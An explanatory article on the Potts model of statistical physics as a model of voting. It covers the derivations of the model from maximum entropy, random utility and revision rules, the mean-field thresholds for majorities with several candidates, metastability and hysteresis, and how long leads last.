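# The Potts model of voting: what a magnet with q states explains about majorities, and where the comparison fails

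## The magnet and the terms borrowed from it

The Potts model is a mathematical model of a magnet. Each atom takes one of q states, where q is a whole number of at least 2, and neighbouring atoms tend to take the same state. The model comes from statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of simple parts behave together when each changes by chance. Since the 1970s physicists have also applied models of this family to people. Each atom stands for a voter, its state for the voter's choice of candidate, and the tendency to match neighbours for a tendency to agree with friends and family. Physicists understand such magnets well, including how one state can come to dominate even though the rules don't favour it.

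A ferromagnet is a material, such as iron, that can stay magnetised with no other magnet nearby. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet and pulls its neighbours into line, while heat jostles the atoms at random. In cool iron, the pull is strong enough to line the atoms up. Above a certain temperature, the jostling breaks up this alignment and the magnetism disappears. *Ising's roots and the transfer-matrix eigenvalues* (Folk and Holovatch, 2024) puts this temperature at roughly 1,000 kelvin for iron.

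The simplest mathematical version of a magnet is the Ising model. Its atoms sit on a lattice (a regular grid), and each has a spin, a variable that is either +1 or −1. Each atom interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The Potts model is the same except that the spin can be any label from 1 to q. The labels have no order, so state 1 is no nearer to state 2 than to state 7, and all that matters is whether two neighbours have the same label. With q = 2, the Potts model is equivalent to the Ising model, but the two score pairs differently. A matching pair scores 1 in both models, while a differing pair scores −1 in the Ising model and 0 in the Potts model, so the same magnet has a Potts coupling twice its Ising coupling.

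Call a full list of every spin's state a pattern. The model then needs only two formulas:

energy of a pattern = −K × (number of neighbouring pairs that agree)

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(−energy)

The coupling K is the strength of the pull toward agreement. The second formula means that each additional agreeing pair multiplies a pattern's probability by exp(K). That factor is 1 at K = 0, where agreement makes no difference, and about 2.72 at K = 1. K is positive in a ferromagnet; a negative K would favour disagreement. Dividing each weight exp(−energy) by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. The zero point of the energy is arbitrary. Beaudin, Pangborn and colleagues (2008) point out in *A Little Statistical Mechanics for the Graph Theorist* that adding energy for disagreements instead of subtracting it for agreements multiplies every weight by the same constant, so the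 probabilities don't change.

K is the physical strength of the pull divided by the temperature. Beaudin and colleagues note that outside physics, "temperature" may stand for any measure of agitation or volatility. Because only the ratio matters, an electorate of impressionable but erratic voters and one of stubborn but steady voters can have the same K and behave identically in the model.

The exponential rule is established physics for a magnet that exchanges heat with its surroundings, but applying it to voters is an assumption that requires separate justification.

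### Three voters in a triangle

Three voters who all know one another and choose among three candidates can vote in 27 possible patterns. In 3 of them the vote is unanimous and all three pairs agree. In 6 of them everyone votes differently and no pair agrees. The other 18 have exactly one agreeing pair, because there are three ways to choose the pair, three candidates it can support, and two candidates left for the third voter.

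| Result | Number of patterns | Weight of each | Chance at K = 0 | Chance at K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 3 | exp(3K) | 11.1% | 52.3% |
| Two against one | 18 | exp(K) | 66.7% | 42.5% |
| All different | 6 | 1 | 22.2% | 5.2% |

With no coupling, unanimity happens by chance one time in nine. At K = 1, its probability is 3exp(3) / (3exp(3) + 18exp(1) + 6), or about 0.52.

At K = 1 any particular unanimous pattern is about 7.4 times as probable as any particular two-against-one pattern, but there are six times as many two-against-one patterns. Physicists call the logarithm of the number of patterns that give a result the entropy of that result. Two-against-one has the higher entropy, so in the triangle unanimity becomes the more likely of the two results only when K exceeds about 0.9, where the effect of agreement outweighs the difference in entropy.

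Stronger coupling makes a lopsided result more likely but favors no candidate. At K = 1 each candidate has the same 17.4% chance of winning every vote, and at any K each gets exactly a third of the vote when averaged over all patterns.

### Order, disorder and the change between them

In the triangle, the chance of unanimity rises smoothly as K grows, but a large electorate behaves differently. A hundred voters with three candidates have about 5 × 10^47 patterns, of which only three are unanimous, so entropy strongly favors disagreement. The number of pairs that can agree also grows with the electorate, and the weight of agreement grows exponentially with that number. Because both effects compound with every voter added, a tiny advantage per voter becomes overwhelming in a large enough electorate, and the typical result can change character at one definite value of K, called the critical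 coupling.

Below the critical coupling strength, the model is in the disordered state, in which all q candidates have shares of 1/q apart from chance fluctuations. Above it, the model is in the ordered state, in which one candidate leads although the model treats all candidates alike. The change between these states is a phase transition, which is continuous if the leader's share grows from 1/q without a jump and first-order if the share jumps.

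Order does not require unanimity, or even a majority. A majority is more than half the votes, while a plurality is more votes than any rival has. With five candidates, a split of 40% for the leader and 15% for each rival would be an ordered state with a plurality but no majority.

Some arrangements of neighbours do not allow order. If voters stand in a long line and each listens only to the people on either side, splitting the line into two blocs breaks only one agreeing pair, and the split can fall anywhere. Even at K = 5 with two candidates, about one link in 150 joins people who disagree, so a line of many thousands breaks into many blocs and neither candidate gains a lasting lead. On a two-dimensional grid, a dissenting bloc disagrees with its neighbours along its whole border, which grows with the bloc, so order can survive.

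An external field, written h, pushes each spin toward one state regardless of its neighbours' states, as a bar magnet pushes on nearby iron. It lowers the energy by h for every spin in the favoured state. In the triangle with K = 0, where voters do not influence each other, and h = 1, each voter picks the favoured candidate with a probability of about 58%. Because a field alone can produce a lopsided result, such a result is not enough to show social influence.

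Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, stress that the Ising model does not itself specify how the system changes over time, and the same is true of the Potts model. The energy function determines how often each pattern occurs in the long run, but describing how voters get from one pattern to the next, and how quickly, requires a further assumption.

### From Oxford magnets to electorates

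The physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the two-state magnet in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved it for atoms in a line. Ising's 1924 thesis and 1925 paper showed that this chain has no magnetism at any temperature above zero, for the reason the line of voters illustrates. Folk and Holovatch report that Ising blamed this on the model being too idealised, and tried to repair it by letting the atoms point sideways as well as up and down. The resulting three-state model anticipated the Potts model by almost thirty years, but Ising left it out of the 1925 paper and few people noticed it. The two-state model became important only later, above all when Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional case exactly in 1944 and found a phase transition.

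Renfrey Potts was an Australian doctoral student at Oxford. Near the end of his doctorate, his supervisor Cyril Domb suggested looking at a magnet with more than two states, as Campbell and Taylor (2014) recount in *Renfrey Burnard Potts 1925–2005*. Domb had in mind arrows that could point in q evenly spaced directions. Domb later recalled, in an account Folk and Holovatch reprint, that Potts found the method for locating the transition extended to a model that distinguishes neighbours only by whether they are the same or different, but not to q arrows.

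With four or more arrows, some directions are close together and others are opposed, a little like parties on a political spectrum. In the Potts model, all the parties are equally far apart.

MacTutor's *Renfrey Burnard Potts* dates Potts's doctorate to 1951. The paper followed in 1952, which is probably why Beaudin and colleagues give that year for the thesis. Potts never worked on the model again, and wide interest in it began in the early 1970s.

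The first social uses came at about the same time, with two-state models. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) name a 1971 model by Weidlich as the first account of opinion by a physicist, but they date the Ising model's first use in the field to 1982. Mullick and Sen also credit Weidlich with the magnetic analogy. The summary of Weidlich's work in *Phase diagrams of lattice models on Cayley tree and chandelier network* (2022) seems to support them. It describes a group's "tension", which is lowest when all its members agree with each other, as a coupling would favour, and with the government, which acts as a field.

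Galam, Gefen and Shapir's *Sociophysics*, submitted in 1980 and published in 1982, models a strike in a large plant rather than voting. Each pair of workers adds to the general dissatisfaction if one works while the other strikes, and pay acts as the field. When contact between workers is strong enough, the plant settles collectively into work or into a strike, and it can stay there after conditions have turned against it. Ending a strike therefore takes more money than preventing it would have.

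The word "voter" has a separate origin. In 1973 Clifford and Sudbury modelled competing species with a process in which each site copies a random neighbour, and in 1975 Holley and Liggett named it the voter model. The name describes a natural interpretation of the rule and was not based on election data.

Models with more than two candidates remained less common. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) still describes +1 and −1 as the usual opinions in the main physics models. Nicolao and Ostilli (2019) used a q-state Potts model to analyse Twitter messages about elections, and wrote in *Critical states in Political Trends* that earlier social uses with q above 2 were "not abundant". A more recent example, *Collective communication in a transparent world* (2025), represents a highly connected society with a Potts model in which everyone influences everyone else, and treats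 one dominant state as consensus.

### What each term stands for

The table pairs the physical terms with their meanings in elections. The last column gives the closest equivalents in the strike model, which used much the same physics for a different purpose.

| Physical term | In an election | In the strike of Galam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | A voter's current choice, from 1 to q | A worker's output, from −1 (striking) to +1 (full production) |
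| Number of states, q | Number of candidates | Two extremes, work and strike |
| Coupling, K | Pull toward agreement with friends and family, relative to randomness | Contact between workers, relative to randomness |
| Energy | Score for a pattern of votes, lower when more pairs agree | Dissatisfaction |
| External field, h | A push that ignores how others vote, such as a campaign | Effective salary |
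| Disordered state | Every candidate near 1/q | "Individual phase" |
| Ordered state | One candidate leads though the rules favour none | "Collective phase" |
| Phase transition | Switch from an even race to a clear leader | Switch between those phases |

The ease of swapping these labels is a reason for suspicion. Some rows are harmless, because anyone can count candidates and votes. But Mullick and Sen concede that social models have no energy, and in an election the word is only shorthand for how probable a pattern is. K and h may well correspond to something real, but no ballot records them. Nicolao and Ostilli complained that, without a link between such terms and data, statistical mechanics in social science "remains a merely pictorial description".

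Galam and colleagues expected a broader objection, that people are too complicated, too different from one another and subject to too many influences to be described by a theory of particles. They answered that physics routinely describes complicated bodies with a few numbers, and that very different systems behave alike near a phase transition, where most of their details have little effect. This is a good answer to the claim that detail must always matter, but it does not establish that most details can be ignored in an electorate.

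The strike model is more than an analogy because it has a testable consequence. It implies that a strike costs more to end than to prevent, which was not one of its assumptions and which a plant's records could in principle contradict. A voting model would need consequences of the same kind, and a way to estimate K without using the election result it is meant to explain. Otherwise, "strong coupling" is just another name for a lopsided vote and doesn't explain it.

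## From a voter's choice to a Potts spin

Voters are not in contact with a heat bath, so the exponential rule needs another justification. At least three arguments lead to it, though K means something different in each. One starts from what an observer knows about the votes, a second from what voters want, and a third from how they change their minds.

### Maximum entropy: a summary of the votes

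Suppose an observer has watched the three voters in the triangle through many elections and recorded only that, on average, two of the three pairs agreed. Many distributions over the 27 patterns fit that average. The voters might be unanimous two-thirds of the time and all different otherwise, or unanimous half the time and split two against one the other half. But each of these distributions rules out one kind of result, and the observer has no evidence for that. The maximum-entropy method selects the most random distribution that still gives the right average.

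The usual measure of randomness is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a pattern and the sum runs over all patterns. For equally likely patterns it reduces to the entropy already used for the triangle. Write A for the number of agreeing pairs in a pattern. To maximise the entropy while holding the average of A fixed, and while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, attach a multiplier to each condition (K and μ) and set the derivative with respect to each p to zero:

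−ln p − 1 + K × A + μ = 0

so that p ∝ exp(K × A)

This is the Potts formula. The observer adjusts K until the average number of agreeing pairs has the required value. For the triangle, an average of two agreeing pairs gives K = ln(1 + √3), or about 1.005. An average of one gives K = 0, because voters who ignore each other also agree, on average, in one pair out of three.

Nicolao and Ostilli, who later fitted such models to tweets, start from more detailed data, namely how often each voter backs each candidate and how often each pair of voters makes each pair of choices. The most random distribution with these frequencies is a generalised Potts model, with a separate field for every voter and candidate and a separate coupling for every combination of two voters and two choices. The ordinary Potts model is the special case in which agreement between two voters has the same effect whoever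 they are and whichever candidate they choose. If the voters are also interchangeable, every pair has the same coupling, J/N, where N is the number of voters. This is the mean-field model.

The argument holds even if voters do not influence one another or want anything in particular, as long as the averages come from a steady pattern of behaviour. But Nicolao and Ostilli note that the result is guaranteed to match the real distribution only in the limit of infinitely many measured averages.

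This approach can describe votes on the US Supreme Court well while revealing little about their causes. *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (2013) fitted the two-choice version to the nine justices of the Rehnquist court, using correlations between pairs of justices. In the fitted model, as in the real votes, unanimous decisions were twice as likely as 5–4 splits. The model also reproduced the probabilities of different majority sizes to within about 10%. If the justices had voted independently, they would have been unanimous only about 1% of the time.

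Lee (2017), in *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century*, extended the method to 36 justices who served between 1946 and 2016, many of whom never sat together. Lee writes that the couplings "do not imply causal interaction between the justices", and a comparison with a standard model from political science supports this. In that model, each justice votes independently, and justices agree because they hold similar policy positions. It needed over a hundred times as many parameters and fitted the data less well, but it produced very similar blocs and a similar tendency to consensus. So votes that look strongly coupled can come from people who don't influence each other. Neighbours in an electorate often share an income bracket, a church or a newspaper, and any of these would raise a K estimated this way.

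### Random utility: voters who gain from matching

For K to mean influence, the derivation has to put influence in. Economists did this with a model of choice in which people get some benefit from doing what others do. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, worked it out for choices between two options, and *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* extended it to any finite number. In an election, the benefit (or utility) a voter gets from choosing candidate k would be

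utility of k = private value of k + g × (expected share of k) + s × (random taste for k)

Here g is the gain from matching other voters and s is the size of the random tastes. The voter knows these tastes but the modeller doesn't. Each voter picks the candidate with the highest utility.

The standard assumption, known as the logit form, is that the random tastes are independent and follow the double exponential distribution. The upper tail of that distribution falls off exponentially, so a fixed bonus for one candidate multiplies its chance of clearing any high bar by a roughly constant factor. Working out which candidate comes top then gives

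chance of choosing k ∝ exp(h_k + J × expected share of k)

with J = g/s and h_k = (private value of k)/s. This is also how a voter in the mean-field Potts model behaves, because N voters with a coupling of J/N each exert a combined pull of J times the candidate's share. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) points out that the logit model without the social term is equivalent to the physics of particles that do not interact. Private values act as external fields, and the gain from matching supplies the coupling.

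Voters here respond to the shares they expect, so the model also needs a rule for expectations. Brock and Durlauf require them to be correct on average, which gives one equation per candidate:

share of k = exp(h_k + J × share of k) / (sum of the same expression over all candidates)

A set of shares that solves these equations is self-consistent, meaning that if voters expect it, they bring it about. With no fields, equal shares always solve them. Blume, Durlauf and colleagues (2010) show in *Identification of Social Interactions* that, in the notation used here, there are at least three self-consistent outcomes whenever J is greater than q. They explain that the condition depends on q because, with more candidates, a voter is more likely to have an unusually strong random taste for one of them, so the expected result can sway fewer voters.

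The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose there are three candidates and J = 4 ln 2, which is about 2.77, less than 3. If voters expect shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the weights are exp(J/2) = 4 for the leader and exp(J/4) = 2 for each rival, which give exactly those shares. But an even race is also possible if the same voters expect one. Their tastes and their desire to match are the same either way, and any of the three candidates could have been the leader.

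This derivation assumes much more about voters than maximum entropy does, because they must want to match others and must forecast the result correctly. Durlauf, in *A Framework for the Study of Individual Behavior and Social Interactions*, acknowledges that correct expectations are a controversial assumption. The defence is that various learning processes lead to the same outcomes, and that the interesting behaviour comes from feedback between the individual and the group, which doesn't depend on perfect foresight. In two-option models the logit form is also mostly a convenience. Blume and colleagues report that other distributions of tastes still produce a threshold, though its value changes. Durlauf also calls the language of utility tautological at this level of abstraction, since any behaviour maximises something, so the substantive claim is that g is positive.

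The equations also don't give the probabilities of the self-consistent outcomes they list. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, compare the equations with a version in which people respond to the choices others have actually made. With two options, no field and a strong enough desire to match, the equations have three solutions, one of which is an even split. In the version with observed choices, the probability concentrates on the two unanimous patterns as the random tastes shrink. An electorate would then hardly ever be evenly split, even though an even split still solves the equations.

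### Revision rules: voters who reconsider one at a time

Observed choices lead to the most concrete of the derivations. Pick one voter at random, count how many of that voter's neighbours currently back each candidate, and let the voter choose again with

chance of choosing k ∝ exp(K × number of neighbours backing k)

The process then repeats, each time with another voter picked at random. Physicists call this the heat-bath rule, or Glauber dynamics, after Glauber's 1963 work on the two-state magnet. Voters with logit tastes would behave this way if they gained from matching each neighbour and drew new tastes every time they reconsidered.

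A voter has four neighbours and must choose between three candidates, A, B and C. Two neighbours back A, one backs B and one backs C. At K = 1 the weights are e² for A and e for each of the others, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. The voter's own previous choice does not affect these probabilities. The last column of the table shows the same voter when all four neighbours back A.

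| K | Chooses A (two neighbours) | Chooses B (one neighbour) | Chooses C (one neighbour) | Chooses A if all four back A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 31% | 31% | 53% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 96% |
| 3 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% | over 99.99% |

At K = 0.2 the neighbours have little influence, and even when they all agree, the voter joins them only about half the time. At K = 3 a lead of one neighbour is nearly enough to decide the voter's choice.

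The exponential is an assumption about how voters respond to the number of neighbours who support each option. When two neighbours support A, one supports B and one supports C, a voter who copies a random neighbour chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The Potts rule matches these at K = ln 2 (about 0.69). But when all four neighbours support A, the copier always chooses A, while the Potts voter at that K does so 89% of the time, so no single K reproduces copying in both cases.

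Why should a rule about single voters lead to the Potts distribution for the whole electorate? Compare two patterns that differ only in one voter's choice, which is a in one pattern and b in the other. Let n_a and n_b be the numbers of neighbours backing a and b, and let R be the number of agreeing pairs that don't involve this voter. The sum of the voter's weights, S, is the same in both patterns because the neighbours haven't moved. If the patterns already occur with their Potts probabilities, the traffic between them is

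from a to b: proportional to exp(K(R + n_a)) × exp(K × n_b)/S

from b to a: proportional to exp(K(R + n_b)) × exp(K × n_a)/S

The two are equal, so each pattern gets back whatever probability it loses to the other. This property is called detailed balance. *Glauber Dynamics for Sampling Colorings* (2026) states that any process satisfying it for some distribution leaves that distribution unchanged, and *Comparison of Swendsen-Wang and Heat-Bath Dynamics* (2011) applies the same reasoning to the Potts model. Since a series of revisions can turn any pattern into any other, the electorate also approaches the Potts distribution from every starting point. Voters keep changing their minds, but the long-run frequency of each pattern becomes steady.

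We can check this on the triangle. At K = 1, a voter in a unanimous group who reconsiders switches to one particular rival with probability 10.7%. If that voter then reconsiders again, the probability of switching back is 78.7%. The return is about 7.4 times as likely as the departure, but the unanimous pattern is also 7.4 times as probable as the two-against-one pattern, so switches between the two patterns are equally frequent in both directions.

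The proof requires influence to be mutual. When a voter switches from a to b, the number of agreeing pairs across the electorate changes by n_b − n_a, the same difference that sets the voter's own odds. If one person listens to another who doesn't listen back, these two quantities no longer match and the proof fails. Voters must also reconsider one at a time. Two friends who disagree and reconsider at the same moment tend to swap candidates and so continue to disagree.

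Each voter responds only to their neighbours and need not pursue agreement in the electorate as a whole. The energy function is a by-product of these responses. It doesn't measure total satisfaction, because it counts each agreeing pair once even though both voters benefit.

Election results could fit the Potts distribution perfectly without showing that voters follow this particular rule, or how fast they make up their minds, because other rules produce the same long-run distribution. In the Metropolis rule, which Mullick and Sen describe for two states, a voter considers one alternative and accepts it if it has at least as many supporters among the neighbours as the current choice. Otherwise the voter accepts it with probability exp(−K × the shortfall). *Metastability in the Potts model* (2020) finds that the heat-bath rule reaches the long-run distribution faster than the Metropolis rule,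 especially when q is large. For two opinions in a fully mixed population, Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion models, data, and politics*, characterise all the revision processes that share a given long-run distribution, and match that distribution to one obtained from maximum entropy.

### What temperature can mean for a voter

In both behavioural derivations, temperature is replaced by s, the size of the random part of the choice. K is the gain from matching one neighbour, divided by s. Physicists know what temperature is in a magnet, but in voters it could correspond to several things.

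Some of the apparent randomness in how people vote comes from private reasons. A voter may have had a bad week at a public hospital, or may have gone to school with one of the candidates. Such reasons look random only to people who don't know them. Blume and Durlauf allow for this explanation and also for bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people work out what is best for them.

Inattention is a more specific version of that limit. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay consider people who can study their options before choosing but find this costly. Their best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities given by a generalised logit formula that depends on the true payoffs and their prior beliefs. In the Potts model, these beliefs would act as a field and the cost of attention as the temperature.

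If s mostly reflects inattention, a dramatic election that gets everyone following the news should lower s and raise K, even though people care no more than before about what their friends think. If s instead reflects a real variety of private reasons, more attention has no obvious effect on s, and might even raise it by giving people more to disagree about.

The revision rule has voters draw new tastes every time they reconsider, but many people keep much the same political tastes for decades. For isolated individuals the distinction hardly matters. The economist Daniel McFadden argued that one person with changing tastes is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed ones. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) quotes this argument and replies that it is in general incorrect once people influence each other. Fixed tastes correspond to a different magnet,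 one at zero temperature in which every atom has its own permanent field. If tastes are redrawn, a long enough run of coincidences can carry the whole electorate from one candidate to another, whereas if they are fixed, votes stop changing once nobody wants to switch, unless something changes from outside. Real electorates seem likely to have some of each, so a single temperature is at best an approximation.

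Even with the right reading, we cannot estimate the gain from matching and the noise separately from data on choices. If g, s and the private values of the candidates all double, every probability in the model stays the same. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that, in logit models generally, only the products of the scale and the other coefficients can be estimated, so researchers usually set the scale to 1. The identification result that Blume and colleagues give for the multinomial model also recovers the parameters only "up to scale", and it requires the researcher to know the distribution of the random tastes in advance.

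Bierlaire adds that the scale exists even though the data do not determine it, and that it matters when someone applies the model to a specific case. Suppose a researcher estimates K = 1 and h = 0.5 in one election and wants to predict the next. If voters are half as noisy the next time, K becomes 2 and h becomes 1. If they instead care twice as much about matching their neighbours, K becomes 2 but h stays at 0.5. Comparing the two elections could therefore distinguish a change in noise from a change in social pressure, but only if the private value of the candidates stayed the same, which vote counts alone cannot establish.

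## When a majority appears and how long it lasts

In the mean-field model, every voter influences every other voter equally, with a coupling of J/N per pair. No real electorate works like this, and the thresholds below change once voters have particular friends and neighbours. But the model can be solved exactly because it depends only on each candidate's share of the vote.

### Which shares can sustain themselves

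With no external fields, the self-consistency equation makes each candidate's share proportional to exp(J × share). Taking logarithms shows that ln(share) − J × share is the same for every candidate. This quantity rises until the share reaches 1/J and then falls, so it takes any given value at most twice. The candidates therefore have at most two different shares, however many candidates there are.

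That still allows for two or more joint leaders. Lee (2021), in *Energy Landscape and Metastability of Curie-Weiss-Potts Model*, proves that such arrangements never last. (This is not the Lee of the Supreme Court study.) The only outcomes that can last are the even split and a single leader, with share x, ahead of q − 1 rivals who all have the same share y. Dividing the leader's equation by a rival's gives x/y = exp(J(x − y)), so

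J = ln(x/y) / (x − y), where y = (1 − x)/(q − 1)

It is easiest to use this formula backwards, by picking a share for the leader and reading off the coupling that would sustain it.

| Leader's share | J needed with two candidates | J needed with three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | – | 2.877 |
| 50% | 2 (an even split) | 2.773 |
| 60% | 2.027 | 2.747 |
| 66.7% | 2.079 | 2.773 |
| 80% | 2.310 | 2.971 |
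| 90% | 2.747 | 3.400 |

With two candidates, a bigger lead always needs a stronger coupling. No lead sustains itself at J = 2 or below. Just above 2, the gap between the candidates is about √(3(J − 2)/2), so it grows from zero without a jump. The growth is still quick, and a coupling 1% above the threshold gives a gap of 17 percentage points.

With three candidates, the required coupling falls as the leader's share rises from a third to about 58.5%, where the coupling reaches its minimum of 2.746, and then rises. Large leads can therefore last at couplings too weak to sustain small ones.

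The chance that a voter who reconsiders will pick a given candidate rises with that candidate's share of the vote along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the chance is 50%. With two candidates, an even split is already at the steepest point, so each additional percentage point of support raises the leader's chance by less than the one before. With three candidates, the chance at an even split is 33%, where the curve is still getting steeper, so each additional point raises the leader's chance by more than the one before until the chance reaches 50%.

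### The critical coupling and the jump

At J = 2.8, three candidates could have an even split or a large lead, and the self-consistency equation doesn't say which is more likely. For that we need the probability of each result, which combines the number of patterns that produce it with the weight of each pattern. For large N,

ln(probability)/N = −Σ share × ln(share) + (J/2) × Σ share² + a constant

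The first term is the entropy per voter and is largest for an even split. The second comes from the agreeing pairs and is largest when the vote is unanimous. Since the expression is multiplied by N, a result that scores 0.001 higher than another is e^1000 times as likely in an electorate of a million.

For three candidates, an even split and a lopsided one have the same total of entropy and agreement when the coupling J is 4 ln 2, or about 2.773. The even split's total is ln 3 + J/6 = 1.5607. A split of 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7% has less entropy (0.8676) but a larger agreement term (0.6931), which gives the same total. The even split has the higher total below this coupling, and the lopsided split has the higher total above it.

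Costeniuc, Ellis and Touchette, in *Complete Analysis of Phase Transitions and Ensemble Equivalence for the Curie-Weiss-Potts Model*, prove the general result. For q of 3 or more, the critical coupling is

J = 2(q − 1) ln(q − 1) / (q − 2)

and the leader's share jumps there from 1/q to (q − 1)/q. Beyond that point it grows smoothly towards 100%.

| Candidates | Critical coupling | Leader's share just below | Leader's share just above | Each rival just above |
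|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50%, then rising smoothly | 50%, then falling smoothly |
| 3 | 2.773 | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 3.296 | 25% | 75% | 8% |
| 5 | 3.697 | 20% | 80% | 5% |

With three or more candidates, a majority appears at once, with no stage at which the leader has only a plurality. The majority is also larger when there are more candidates, because there are then many more ways to divide the vote evenly. Overcoming this entropy takes a stronger coupling, which supports a larger lead. At the transition, the leader has (q − 1)² times as many votes as each rival.

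A plurality can also solve the equation. In the earlier example with five candidates, 40% for the leader and 15% for each of the others is a solution at J = 3.92, but an unstable one. If the leader's share slips a little below 40%, it tends to keep falling until the race is even, and if it rises a little above, it tends to keep rising to about 87%. In the mean-field model with identical candidates, a lasting lead is always a majority. Real elections with several candidates often have winners with less than half the vote, so some assumption in this version of the model must be wrong for them. The candidates may not be alike, voters may have fixed preferences, or the influence may work differently.

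The jump also depends on holding J fixed. Costeniuc and colleagues find that the transition is continuous if the energy is held fixed instead. (Their proof of the formula for the shares covers three candidates; for more, it rests on a conjecture that they checked numerically.) The difference matters for the maximum-entropy derivation. Suppose an observer knows that 37.5% of all pairs of voters agree. If this is true of every election, the most likely shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. If it is only the average over many elections, maximum entropy gives a Potts model almost exactly at the critical coupling. Three elections out of four are then evenly split, with a third of pairs agreeing. In the fourth, the leader has two-thirds of the vote and half of pairs agree.

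### Two states at the same coupling

At J = 2.773, an even split and a large lead are about equally probable. But an electorate already in one of these states doesn't necessarily move to the other when J crosses that value. The table shows the chance that a voter who reconsiders picks the current leader when there are three candidates and the other two are tied.

| Leader's current share | Picks the leader at J = 2.5 | At J = 2.773 | At J = 3.2 |
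|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 39.1% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| 50% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| 66.7% | 63.6% | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| 80% | 74.2% | 77.7% | 82.4% |

At J = 2.5 the chance is below the current share for every lead, so all leads shrink. At J = 3.2 even a tiny lead grows until the leader has about 86%. At J = 2.773 the dividing point is the split of 50%, 25% and 25% from the last section, which sustains itself at exactly this coupling. A leader that starts below 50% loses its lead, and one that starts above 50% moves to 66.7%.

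If a candidate's share is slightly above 1/q, the voters who reconsider reproduce a fraction J/q of that lead. Small leads therefore shrink when J is below q, and the even split is stable against small disturbances. The condition J > q, which Blume and colleagues found for multiple self-consistent outcomes, marks where the even split becomes unstable, but large leads are possible with J well below q.

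With three candidates, the electorate therefore passes through four ranges of J:

- Below 2.746, only the even split lasts.
- From 2.746 to 2.773, the even split is the more probable state, but an existing lead can persist.
- From 2.773 to 3, a lead is the more probable state, but an existing even split can persist.
- Above 3, only leads last.

Physicists call a state metastable if it persists even though another state is far more probable. Spinodal points are the couplings at which metastable states appear or disappear. For three candidates, *Metastability of non-reversible, mean-field Potts model with three spins* (Landim and Seo, 2016) gives the thresholds as 1.8304, 1.8484 and 2. The paper represents spins as three arrows 120 degrees apart, which makes its coupling two-thirds of J, so these are the same values on a different scale.

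Metastability makes the result depend on history, an effect called hysteresis. If J slowly rises in a large electorate, perhaps because people start talking about politics more, the three candidates stay level past 2.773 and up to 3, where one of them jumps to about 81%. If J then slowly falls, that candidate stays ahead even below 2.773, with a share that shrinks to 58.5% at J = 2.746 before the lead collapses. Between 2.746 and 3, J alone doesn't determine whether there is a leader. The strike model of Galam and colleagues also has hysteresis.

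The range of J in which a lead is possible and the even split is still stable widens with more candidates. It runs from 3.219 to 4 with four candidates and from 3.564 to 5 with five. With two candidates there is no such range, because a lead becomes possible at J = 2, the same value at which the even split becomes unstable.

Two-candidate races also give more warning of a majority than three-candidate races. Nicolao and Ostilli calculate that in an even race the variance of the shares is 1/(1 − J/q) times what it would be if voters ignored each other. With two candidates, this factor grows without limit as J approaches 2. With three, it is only about 13 at the critical coupling, so the shares swing about 3.6 times as widely as they would if voters ignored each other. In a large electorate that is still a very small swing, and an observer couldn't tell from it that a state with a two-thirds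 majority has become as probable as an even split.

### How long a lead lasts

No lead in a finite electorate is permanent, because voters keep making partly random choices and eventually enough of them will leave the leader at about the same time. A "stable" majority can therefore only mean one that lasts a very long time, and several theorems show how long.

The results mostly concern the mixing time, which is how long it takes, from the worst possible start, for the probabilities of all voting patterns to come close to their long-run values. It measures how long the starting pattern can noticeably influence the electorate. A convenient unit of time is the round, in which each voter reconsiders once on average.

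Cuff, Ding and colleagues (2012) analyse the heat-bath rule for three or more candidates in *Glauber Dynamics for the Mean-Field Potts Model*. Below the lower spinodal point (J = 2.746 with three candidates), the mixing time is about ln N / (2(1 − J/q)) rounds. With three candidates and J = 2.5, an electorate of a million that starts out unanimous loses all trace of that start in about 41 rounds, compared with about 7 if voters ignored each other. The mixing time grows roughly as the cube root of N at the spinodal point and exponentially with N above it.

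The slowdown starts before the critical coupling, while the even split is still the more probable state. Cuff and colleagues show that in this range it affects only an exponentially small fraction of starting patterns, and that the electorate settles as quickly as before from all the others. That fraction is measured by the model's own long-run probabilities at that coupling, so an electorate with a popular incumbent, or one in which J was recently higher, may well start from one of the affected patterns.

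An electorate moving from a lead to an even split has to pass through results that are less probable than either. For three candidates at the critical coupling, the least probable point on the easiest route is the watershed at 50%, 25% and 25%. Its score is 1.5596, compared with 1.5607 for the two lasting states. The difference, more precisely 0.00113 per voter, is the height of the barrier. For N voters, the time needed to cross it is proportional to exp(0.00113 × N). That factor is about 3 for 1,000 voters, 80,000 for 10,000, and 10^49 for 100,000.

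Lee's formula also gives the multiplier, which is about 31 rounds in this case. If a round takes a day, the average lead lasts about three months among 1,000 voters and nearly 7,000 years among 10,000. The three-month figure is rough, because the formula is accurate only when the barrier is high. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 87 under the heat-bath rule, because voters switch less readily than in Lee's version. Neither the approximation nor the choice of rule affects the exponential, which largely determines how long a lead lasts in a large electorate.

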